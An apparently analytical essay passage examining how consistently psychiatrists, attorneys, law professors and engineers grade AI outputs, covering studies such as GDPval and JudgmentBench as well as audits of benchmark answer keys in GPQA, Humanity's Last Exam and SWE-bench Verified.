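A gave the higher score in 52% of comparisons with C, and C did in 15%, with the rest tied. Jafari and colleagues call this disagreement systematic because, if the two had shared a standard but applied it unevenly, each would have given the higher score about equally often. The other pairs were less one-sided. B scored higher than C 37% of the time and lower 31%, probably because C was harsher on empathy and boundaries but more generous on both harm factors.

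In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, each psychiatrist described a different priority. A first asked of any reply, "could this hurt someone?", and generally passed replies that did no harm even if they did little good. B worried about safe replies so cold or generic that the user closes the chat and doesn't try again. C stressed that a reply that works in one cultural community might be completely wrong in another, and that graders don't know how isolated a user is or whom the user could consult.

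C was the most specific about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few replies did. A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

### Principle or error

Jafari and colleagues argue that these differences are principled and that better calibration would not remove them. The boundaries scores are their best evidence, because C's rule explains why nearly every reply got a 2. But a more mundane explanation is that C was arguably just following the rubric and A was not, since the rubric awards a 4 for a "clear role statement" together with a recommendation of professional care when warranted.

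The rubric also fails to cover some replies. It gives a 2 to a reply that both lacks a disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that lacks a disclaimer but stays within its role and recommends seeing a doctor fits none of the five descriptions, so two psychiatrists with the same philosophy could easily score it differently.

A ruling on that point during the practice session might have closed much of the largest gap in the study. Jafari and colleagues object that adjudication would force one psychiatrist to abandon a clinical philosophy, and that longer discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgment. The worry about conformity is fair, but people often apply rules they disagree with, as judges and examiners do. The psychiatrists could have kept their views on what a chatbot should disclose and still agreed on whether a particular reply disclosed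 it.

Clinicians using a more concrete form agreed much more closely about suicide, one of the topics that divided these psychiatrists most. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) describes a test of VERA-MH, a safety benchmark for chatbots. Six clinicians, working in rotating groups of three, rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Their answers to 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave a valid crisis line, determined the ratings. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases. The form also settles the dispute between A and C by classing a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as "suboptimal", with low potential for harm.

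The comparison isn't clean. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which ran the study, and they got feedback after every 30 conversations. The alpha pools all five aspects of safety, so it can rise simply because chatbots do well on some aspects and badly on others. And when two clinicians did disagree, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Even so, Bentley's result makes it harder to put the low agreement among the three psychiatrists down to philosophy alone. (The value judgments don't go away when a form is this specific. The people who write it make them in advance.)

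Consistent disagreement in one direction doesn't prove that graders hold different principles either, since one may simply be harsher. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied people who reviewed job interviews conducted by an AI agent and scored problems such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations overall, though they are unlikely to have held different principles about problems like frozen video.

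The argument that C had a single coherent outlook also rests on a misreading of the harm scales. In the rubric, 5 is the safest score for both severity and likelihood, but Jafari and colleagues treat high scores as meaning more harm. They conclude that C, who gave the highest scores, saw the replies as both more dangerous and less adequate. By the rubric, C considered the replies nearly harmless, and less harmful than A did, even though A emphasized safety. C may have used the scale upside down, but in that case those scores are errors.

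B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, even though a reply can be warm without mentioning that it comes from an AI. B may have formed one overall impression of each reply and used it for both scores. Graders in many fields do this, and evaluation training commonly warns against it.

The interviews can't settle the matter, because the psychiatrists explained their scores only after they had finished, to researchers looking for reasons for the disagreement. The researchers' scheme for coding the transcripts already listed "safety-first" as a possible philosophy. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such explanations. Nine specialists scored business proposals and later described their criteria in a questionnaire. Lin and colleagues then edited a small language model to imitate each specialist's scores, using facts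 about the specialist's background. Adding the stated criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. They suggest that the criteria may be later rationalizations, though the model or the editing method could also be the cause.

Lin and colleagues also had specialists score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. All the reported percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been tiny. None of the psychiatrists rated the same reply twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement arose because each rater's own scores vary from one occasion to another.

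Three people are also too few to represent psychiatry, and Jafari and colleagues claim only to show that such disagreement exists. They later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), a news article from Stanford HAI, which helped fund the study. The poll suggests the three weren't unusual in disagreeing, but an even split could come from differences in philosophy, vague questions or guesswork.

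Agreement varies across other panels. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a mental health reply was desirable, which corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.54 if they were equally strict. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts chose between replies modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy, and their kappa never exceeded 0.123. Differences in harshness can't explain much of that low agreement, because a harsh grader and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply.

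Psychiatrists A and C clearly held different standards on boundaries, and the rubric allowed both. The cause of the disagreement on the other seven factors is still unknown. A better test would have psychiatrists write down their standards before grading, then check whether those standards predict their scores on new replies.

### What an average hides

Suppose a user writes that their family would be better off without them. The model gives the number of a crisis line and urges the user to call a doctor, in brisk, generic wording, and never mentions that it is an AI. Three psychiatrists with the priorities described above might score the reply like this:

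| | Safety first | Engagement first | Attention to culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Empathy | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Boundaries | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |

The average score for boundaries is 3.3, which is closest to 3, the rubric's score for a partial disclaimer. This reply has no disclaimer, and none of the psychiatrists gave it a 3. Another reply might say "I'm not a doctor" but push the user a little too firmly towards one plan, and get 3, 3 and 4. Its average would also be 3.3, although the psychiatrists nearly agree about it and its faults are different. A model trained on the averages would learn that the two replies are equally good on boundaries.

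Averaging does less damage when graders differ only in harshness, because the replies stay in the same order, and training that rewards the better of two answers depends on that order. C's scores for boundaries would barely change the order, since 332 of them are identical. But C's main complaint, that almost every reply fails, would therefore have almost no effect on training.

Even the ranking is reliable only while the same people grade everything. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the interviewing agent they studied improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. The trend flattened in the raw averages because a stricter reviewer had joined partway through.

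Kiana Jafari, the study's first author, told Stanford HAI that averaging wouldn't reach the truth with 3, 10 or 1,000 experts. More graders would at least make the average repeatable. By the standard formula, raising the average's ICC to at least 0.75 would take eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. A second panel of 32 would then produce similar averages. These would be a fair estimate of psychiatrists' overall opinion, but they still may not reflect a standard that any psychiatrist would defend.

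Reducing disagreement to a single label may also make models overconfident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found signs of this in a model trained on people's majority verdicts about hateful and offensive posts. The model was overconfident on the posts that had divided people. The evidence comes from one dataset and an old model, BERT, and the paper only hypothesizes that the same problem affects the reward models used to train chatbots.

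Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers keep the scores separate, label them by the grader's approach and send the most disputed cases to a human. A crisis service could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose priorities suit its callers. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't easily do the same, because the next user could be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. The chatbot also has to send one reply, so the developer still has to decide whose standard that reply should meet.

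## Lawyers and other professionals judging finished work: GDPval and JudgmentBench

Pairwise comparison removes the differences in harshness that affected the psychiatrists' scores. Researchers have also asked professionals to judge finished work this way, including legal memos and spreadsheets. Such work is often much longer than a chatbot's reply and harder to reduce to a list of criteria.

### GDPval

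*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark OpenAI built from real professional work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and supplied finished work for each. To grade a model, another professional in the same occupation reads the request and any background files, then compares the model's work with the human's without being told which is which, and explains the choice in writing.

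The graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional needs to do it. They may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

For the main results, three professionals graded each output on a subset of 220 tasks. Each grader preferred the model's work, preferred the human's, or called a tie. Two graders' verdicts count as full agreement if they match, half if only one is a tie, and none if they favor opposite sides. By this measure, the professionals agreed 70.8% of the time. If any of that figure came from half-agreements, the share of identical verdicts was lower.

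Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less suitable here because the verdicts have an order, but alpha can handle ordered scores. The 70.8% agreement is hard to interpret without some correction for chance. GPT-4o beat the human's work in only 12.5% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875²). For GPT-5, which won 39.0% of its comparisons, chance agreement would be 52%.

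We should therefore expect agreement to fall as models catch up with professionals, even if the graders are just as careful. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is probably true, but chance agreement alone would produce the same pattern. The trend may since have reversed, because chance agreement rises again as a model moves past 50%, and a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports that the top model now wins or ties about 74% of comparisons.

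If chance agreement averaged between 50% and 60% across the models tested, kappa was between about 0.27 and 0.42. The physicians in HealthBench, who answered a yes-or-no question about a much shorter text, had a kappa of about 0.36. So studying the work for more than an hour didn't obviously make professionals agree more.

One likely reason is that the graders considered layout and style as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two accountants who weigh these differently could easily disagree about a well-formatted spreadsheet with one wrong formula.

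OpenAI also asked other professionals to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they thought the model's work was better. They could presumably tell what the first grader had decided, because the option they chose was worded as a disagreement with that grader. This may have made them less willing to disagree.

### The automated grader

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, built on GPT-5, agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the grader's agreement above chance was about a quarter lower than the professionals'. The grader did worse on the outputs of OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favour their own writing. They still recommend human graders.

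Newer models may have closed the gap, but the evidence is limited. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI per unit of energy, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched human experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, or 71.9%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. The figure also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's because the study counted ties as wins for the model.

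Specific criteria again led to much closer agreement in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents. *MKA* applies GDPval's measure of agreement to pass-or-fail verdicts on rubric criteria. Human raters with a background in the subject agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Both figures are well above the 57.6% expected by chance. The criteria must have left the raters almost nothing to interpret.

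The 99.8% agreement shows that people can tell whether an output meets a rubric's criteria, but not that rubrics are the more reliable method. An output that meets more criteria isn't necessarily better, and testing whether it is requires another way to tell which output is better.

### A standard that neither method defines

JudgmentBench was designed to test whether lawyers identify the better output more reliably with rubrics or with comparisons. If researchers defined the better output by rubric score or by lawyers' preference, the method used to define it would automatically win. Yang and colleagues avoided this circularity by deciding which outputs should be better before anyone graded them.

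JudgmentBench prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt named six aspects of quality, such as analytical depth, precision and completeness, and set all six to the same level. The model wrote 50 versions of each task at each level. The tasks came from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included drafting arguments against a summary judgment brief and revising an indemnification clause.

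Fifty-one practising attorneys with 3 to 35 years' experience graded the outputs. For each task, an attorney received one output from each of the three levels and used one of the two methods. Under the rubric method, the attorney scored all three outputs against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. Under the comparison method, the attorney picked the better output in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. Attorneys alternated between methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in total.

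| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when the order is random. Yang and colleagues combined all the attorneys' judgments on each task into one ranking of the three levels, compared it with the intended ranking, and averaged the correlations over the 30 tasks. With only three levels, swapping two adjacent levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.908 means that the combined ranking matched the intended one exactly on most tasks.

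The second row shows how often individual judgments matched the intended order. For rubrics, this is based on the scores that one attorney gave to two outputs, with a tie counting as half a match. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so a single attorney using a rubric did only slightly better than chance.

The 66.9% is only an approximate measure of accuracy, because the intended order holds only on average. Some "good" outputs were probably better than the "excellent" ones they were paired with, and an attorney who preferred them would count as wrong. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the quality levels close together. In their test of the levels, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs.

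### How pooling turns weak verdicts into a good ranking

Judgments that are right only two times in three can still produce a nearly perfect ranking, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

Suppose three attorneys compare the same two levels, and each has a 67% chance of preferring the better one. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.67³ + 3 × 0.67² × 0.33 = 0.30 + 0.44 = 0.74

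The majority of three is therefore right about 74% of the time. Adding more attorneys continues to help:

| Independent graders | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 9 | 86% |
| 17 | 93% |

In JudgmentBench, an average of 17 attorneys compared outputs on each task. Their pooled comparisons ranked the right level higher in 82 of 90 pairings (three for each of the 30 tasks), or 91%, close to the 93% in the table.

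The same arithmetic applies to GDPval. If every comparison had one right verdict and graders made mistakes independently, 70.8% agreement would mean that each grader is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three is right just over 90% of the time. Both assumptions are generous, since some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste.

Pooling also makes graders' scores more reliable. If one grader's scores have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of r, the average of k graders' scores has an ICC of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a blinded evaluation of simulated cases in which the ICC was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two, which matches the formula.

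All of this assumes that graders make their mistakes independently. If every attorney misreads the same third of the pairs, the majority will be right on only 67% of them, however many attorneys vote. Graders' mistakes are also no longer independent if they discuss a case or see each other's verdicts first. And if most graders lean the wrong way on a question, pooling their verdicts makes the result worse. If three independent graders are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

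The attorneys in JudgmentBench were unusually independent because they rarely saw the same outputs. Two attorneys comparing the same pair of quality levels on the same task were usually reading different texts. They agreed 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if each had independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time.

The 0.908 therefore shows that pooled comparisons can rank three *sources* of legal work, which is what a developer needs to choose the best of several models. It isn't evidence that 17 attorneys could rank two particular memos equally well. They would all see the same misleading introduction or striking phrase, so their mistakes would overlap more.

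### Why the rubrics did badly

Single rubric judgments matched the intended order 54.2% of the time, and averaging all the attorneys' rubric scores raised this only to 57% (51 of 90 pairings). The average scores put the excellent level above the intermediate one in 17 of 30 tasks, while the comparisons did so in 29.

Attorneys using the same rubric agreed to some extent. In the few cases (206) where their scores happened to cover the same output, Yang and colleagues report agreement of 0.442, which they call moderate. The scores therefore weren't simply random, but what the attorneys agreed on was only weakly related to the intended quality.

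Most of the criteria failed to separate the levels. Two outputs from different levels got the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time. When an excellent output was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent output got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Many criteria were probably about whether an output mentioned a particular issue, and a strong model will mention most of the obvious issues even when told to be mediocre. Averaging scores from more attorneys can't fix this, because they all use the same criteria.

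A better rubric might well have produced better results. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to the rubrics they used. They also note that rubrics, unlike comparisons, let a developer see from the scores what an output was missing. A developer who knows only that a grader preferred memo A can't tell what to fix in memo B.

### How much of it was length?

Half of the comparisons in JudgmentBench took less than two minutes, whereas GDPval's graders took more than an hour. JudgmentBench's outputs were probably often more than a thousand words long, and some tasks came with documents of over 100 pages. Each output appeared in two comparisons, so attorneys had already seen some of what they were comparing, but many must have skimmed.

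The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a grader who skimmed could have matched the intended order almost perfectly by always choosing the longer document, without knowing any law. The attorneys matched it only 66.9% of the time, so they clearly weren't doing this consistently. But a mild preference for length could still explain much of their success, because pooling judgments strengthens any preference that graders share.

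Yang and colleagues tested this by having 12 of the attorneys redo 300 of their comparisons after the model had rewritten the lower-level output to be longer than the excellent one. The attorneys had originally preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs, but after the change they preferred it in 43.7%.

To isolate the effect of length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it. Attorneys would then prefer the excellent output 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither side, which is the midpoint of 70.3% and 43.7%. About two-thirds of the attorneys' original advantage over a coin flip was therefore associated with length, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 44% to 94%.

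If each attorney were right 57% of the time, a majority of 17 independent attorneys would be right about 72% of the time instead of 93%. If each were right only 43.7% of the time, the majority would prefer the padded lower-level output about 70% of the time. A company that pooled such verdicts to choose between models could confidently choose the more long-winded one.

Yang and colleagues point out that favoring longer outputs isn't necessarily a bias. A longer memo may cover more exceptions, and lengthening the weaker output may have added useful analysis. To find out how often this happened, attorneys would need to read the lengthened outputs carefully, taking much more than two minutes.

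Length also makes the automated graders' results harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of its comparisons, compared with 66.9% for the attorneys. It may have judged the legal work better, or it may have favored longer documents more consistently. All eight automated graders did better with comparisons than with rubrics, but a preference for longer documents could explain that too.

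### Experience

All of these graders were specialists, but some had practised for much longer than others. If subject expertise makes graders more reliable, the most experienced attorneys should have come closest to the intended order. They were the furthest from it:

| Years of practice | Attorneys | Comparisons that matched | Rubric judgments that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
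| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Yang and colleagues mostly use this breakdown to show that comparisons beat rubrics at every level of experience, and say little about the decline. Some of the groups are tiny, and the three least experienced attorneys made only about 50 comparisons in total. The decline could also come from other differences between the groups, such as how they were recruited or how much time their members spent.

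If the decline is real, it may be because senior attorneys are less impressed by length, not because they are worse judges. Their 55.7% is close to the 57.0% that Yang and colleagues estimate for outputs of balanced length. Partners who have spent decades cutting associates' memos may also prefer the shorter output. The follow-up experiment could test this if the researchers reported its results by seniority, though 12 attorneys may be too few.

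### Do the levels match real legal quality?

JudgmentBench tells a model to be "intermediate," which may not produce the mediocre work that lawyers encounter. Real work is usually uneven, such as a brief that is deep but imprecise or thorough but confusing, whereas in JudgmentBench all six qualities rise and fall together. The prompt may also leave stylistic traces that attorneys can notice without thinking about the law.

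Yang and colleagues offer several defences. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience in transactional law reviewed different ways of varying the quality and judged that the prompts produced realistic variation, like that in junior lawyers' work. Using documents by real lawyers would have required measuring the quality of the documents first, which is the problem the study was trying to solve. People also increasingly use such benchmarks to evaluate models, so variation in a model's writing is arguably the right thing to study.

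They also generated outputs that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. Comparisons still beat rubrics, 58% to 45%. But GPT-5.4 did all the grading, so the experiment can't show how attorneys would grade uneven work.

The defences are reasonable, but one attorney's approval is limited evidence, and the results on length show that the worry about surface traces was justified. JudgmentBench provides good evidence that comparisons detected this particular difference better than these rubrics did, but weaker evidence that attorneys can recognize better legal work by comparing documents.

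### Contracts professors

Another Stanford-led study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), used comparisons with no intended ranking of the answers. The researchers recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. The questions covered the facts of cases, explanations of doctrines, hypothetical disputes and the policy behind rules.

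Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM, a Google product, could consult the casebook. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, again with no ties allowed, and never judged their own answers.

When the professors compared an AI answer with a professor's, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. All 16 preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. They also flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI answers. The comparison was a little unfair to the humans, who were told to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research.

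Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors share a professional standard beyond a common liking for AI answers. They measured how often two professors chose the same answer when both saw the same pair, one from Gemini and one from a colleague. The professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. The researchers compare these figures with the minimum agreement they calculate from Gemini's win rate. For a win rate of 76%, the minimum is 52%, so the professors seem to agree much more than the win rate alone requires.

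Two professors who each independently chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time would agree 0.76² + 0.24² = 64% of the time, so the right baseline is 64%, not 52%. Agreement would be as low as 52% only if one professor always chose Gemini's answer when the other chose the human one. The 65% agreement on doctrine and hypotheticals is barely above the 64% baseline. Only the ten policy questions show clearly more agreement than a shared preference for AI would produce, which is surprising because they have the least settled answers.

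Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's when the other professors had also rated that answer highly. This is better evidence that they shared some idea of what makes an answer good, even if they often applied it differently to the same pair of answers.

Salinas and colleagues also tested whether more skilled professors were better judges. They ranked the 16 professors by how often their own answers won, a rough measure of skill. The higher-ranked professors were no better at recognizing strong answers by others. The test could easily have missed a real difference, because it included only 16 people and measured skill by answers written in three minutes. Still, the result is consistent with JudgmentBench, where more experienced attorneys didn't come closer to the intended order.

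Length mattered here too, although the researchers had asked the AI systems to keep to roughly the length of the professors' own sample answers. Of seven features of the text, length was the strongest predictor of which answer a professor chose. Answers that a standard formula rated as easier to read were less likely to win. These features didn't account for all of the AI systems' advantage, so the professors were probably responding to content as well.

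Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick as an automated grader to rank more models, after checking it against the professors. For each professor, they took the majority verdict of the others and counted how often the professor and Llama matched it. Llama matched it about as often as the most typical professor did. But the professors preferred the AI's answer so often that a grader that always chose the AI would also match the majority on most pairs comparing a human's answer with an AI's.

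The study measured which answers the professors preferred, but nobody checked whether those answers were legally correct. The professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer. For at least those 24, the researchers could have had someone independently determine the right answer, then counted how often the professors chose a wrong one.

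## Audits of answer keys written by specialists

In many benchmarks, a specialist writes each question and its answer, and a computer marks every model's output against this answer key. The specialist is in effect grading in advance, so one mistake in the key affects the score of every model tested. These questions are supposed to have a single right answer, unlike the mental health replies that divided the three psychiatrists. So if a second specialist rejects an answer in the key, either one of the specialists is wrong or the question is badly written.

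Researchers have rechecked the answer keys of several well-known benchmarks. The share of answers that failed depends heavily on which questions they checked and what they counted as a failure.

### GPQA

In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists, who had or were pursuing PhDs in the same field, then tried to answer the questions. Skilled people from other fields also tried, with unrestricted web access, and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists chose the key's answer 65% of the time and the non-specialists 34%.

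A second specialist therefore failed to reach the key's answer on about one question in three. Some of the matches must have been luck, because each question has four options. If the specialists guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they worked out the key's answer on about 53% of questions (0.53 + 0.47 × 0.25 = 0.65).

This doesn't mean that a third of the keys are wrong, because the questions were meant to be extremely difficult and the specialists accepted the blame for some of the mismatches. Their accuracy rises to 74% when the clear mistakes they identified in retrospect are left out. If Rein and colleagues removed those mistakes from the total, about 12% of the answers were excluded (0.65 / 0.88 = 0.74). *Sanity Checks* describes the excluded cases as flawed questions, which would put the fault in the benchmark, but Rein and colleagues' summary describes them as the specialists'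 mistakes. The other mismatches could be errors by the specialists or in the keys.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions for which both specialist checkers chose the key's answer and most of the non-specialists did not. Requiring two matches removes most wrong keys if specialists make their mistakes independently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and a specialist chooses the key's answer 70% of the time when it is right but 10% of the time when it is wrong. Both specialists will match 441 of the 900 right keys (900 × 0.7²) and one of the 100 wrong ones (100 × 0.1²). But a wrong answer that most specialists in the field believe will easily pass this check.

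### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organized it. Specialists submitted questions, and the organizers kept only those that leading models failed. Other specialists reviewed these, but didn't have to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

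Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key. Models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, so the organizers discard 760 questions and keep 190. On the 50 questions with a wrong key, a model that works out the right answer is marked wrong, so all 50 stay in. The exam now has 240 questions, and 21% of the keys are wrong, up from 5% of those submitted. Reviewers could remove the questions with wrong keys, but a five-minute check is least likely to catch an error when the question is very hard.

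FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It used AI analysis and human review to compare the answers with published research. About 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

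Phan and colleagues replied with lower figures in an appendix to their paper. They estimate that specialists disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the exam's public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they intend to keep updating.

The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own specialists made the final decision. Where a question looked fixable, two independent teams proposed repairs, and the in-house specialists chose between them or combined them.

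Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged. Zhai and colleagues revised 1,143 and classified the remaining 689 as uncertain. These figures make the exam look worse than it is, because some of the revised questions were faulty only in their explanations, which don't affect scores.

The models' scores give a better estimate of how many faults mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 percentage points on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the answer, and 9.95 points on all the text-only questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95 / 38.04 = 26% of the total. The scores of four other models also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. This share includes questions with a right answer but garbled notation, but leaves out any wrong answers among the uncertain questions.

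The estimates for this one exam therefore vary widely:

| Auditor | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Answer incorrect or misleading, judged by published research | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Public set | Specialists disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Specialists disagreed with the answer | 18% |
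| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one specialist disagreed | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only | Wording or answer needed changing | about 26% |

The 18% and the 25% differ only in how many objections it takes to reject an answer. Rejecting an answer after one objection catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers. If three reviewers each mistakenly and independently object to 5% of correct answers, about 14% of correct answers will receive at least one objection. Published research is also an imperfect standard, since a specialist writing a question at the edge of a field may know that an older paper is wrong.

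Some of the corrections are debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model does both jobs. The key's answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate on real hardware might defend the original answer.

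After the repairs, the faulty questions were easier for the models than the rest of the exam. GPT-5.2's score on them rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, compared with 43.3% on the text-only exam as a whole. All seven models with reported scores did better on the repaired questions than overall. We would expect this if many of these questions had got into the exam only because a wrong key made the models appear to fail.

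A less flattering explanation is that Zhai and colleagues moved the key towards the answers models tend to give, since they used models' answers as evidence. Specialists made the final decisions, but agreement among several models may have influenced them. Alibaba also develops Qwen, one of the tested model families, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, near the low end of the other models' gains of 7.8 to 11.5.

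### SWE-bench Verified

In software, the key is often a set of tests instead of an answer. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the existing code and a description of the problem, but not the tests, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes every test, including those that came with the developers' own fix.

Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with experienced software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers independently checked each problem for vague descriptions and tests that would reject a correct fix. The review produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that became a standard measure of coding ability.

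OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. It covered the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem's tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A working fix that used any other name would fail.
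- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the description left out. In one case, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covered one of them, but the tests checked all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. The Decoder applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, reporting that at least that share of its tasks were flawed.

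Auditing only the questions that models fail raises the error rate the audit finds, just as keeping only those questions raises the error rate of a dataset. In the earlier example, checking 100 of the submitted questions at random would turn up about five wrong keys, while checking 100 of the questions that models failed would turn up about 21. Both figures are correct, but only the first estimates the error rate across all the submitted questions.

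OpenAI's audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. The tests for those problems probably don't reject many correct fixes, since o3 passed them reliably. But some may accept broken code, which an audit of failures can't detect because the model appears to have succeeded. The overall share of faulty problems could therefore be above 16.4%.

All 82 faulty problems had passed the 2024 screening. One likely reason is that an engineer reading a test finds it hard to imagine every other way to solve the problem. A working fix that fails the test makes the fault much easier to see. The second audit also used at least twice as many engineers per problem, and they may have applied a stricter standard.

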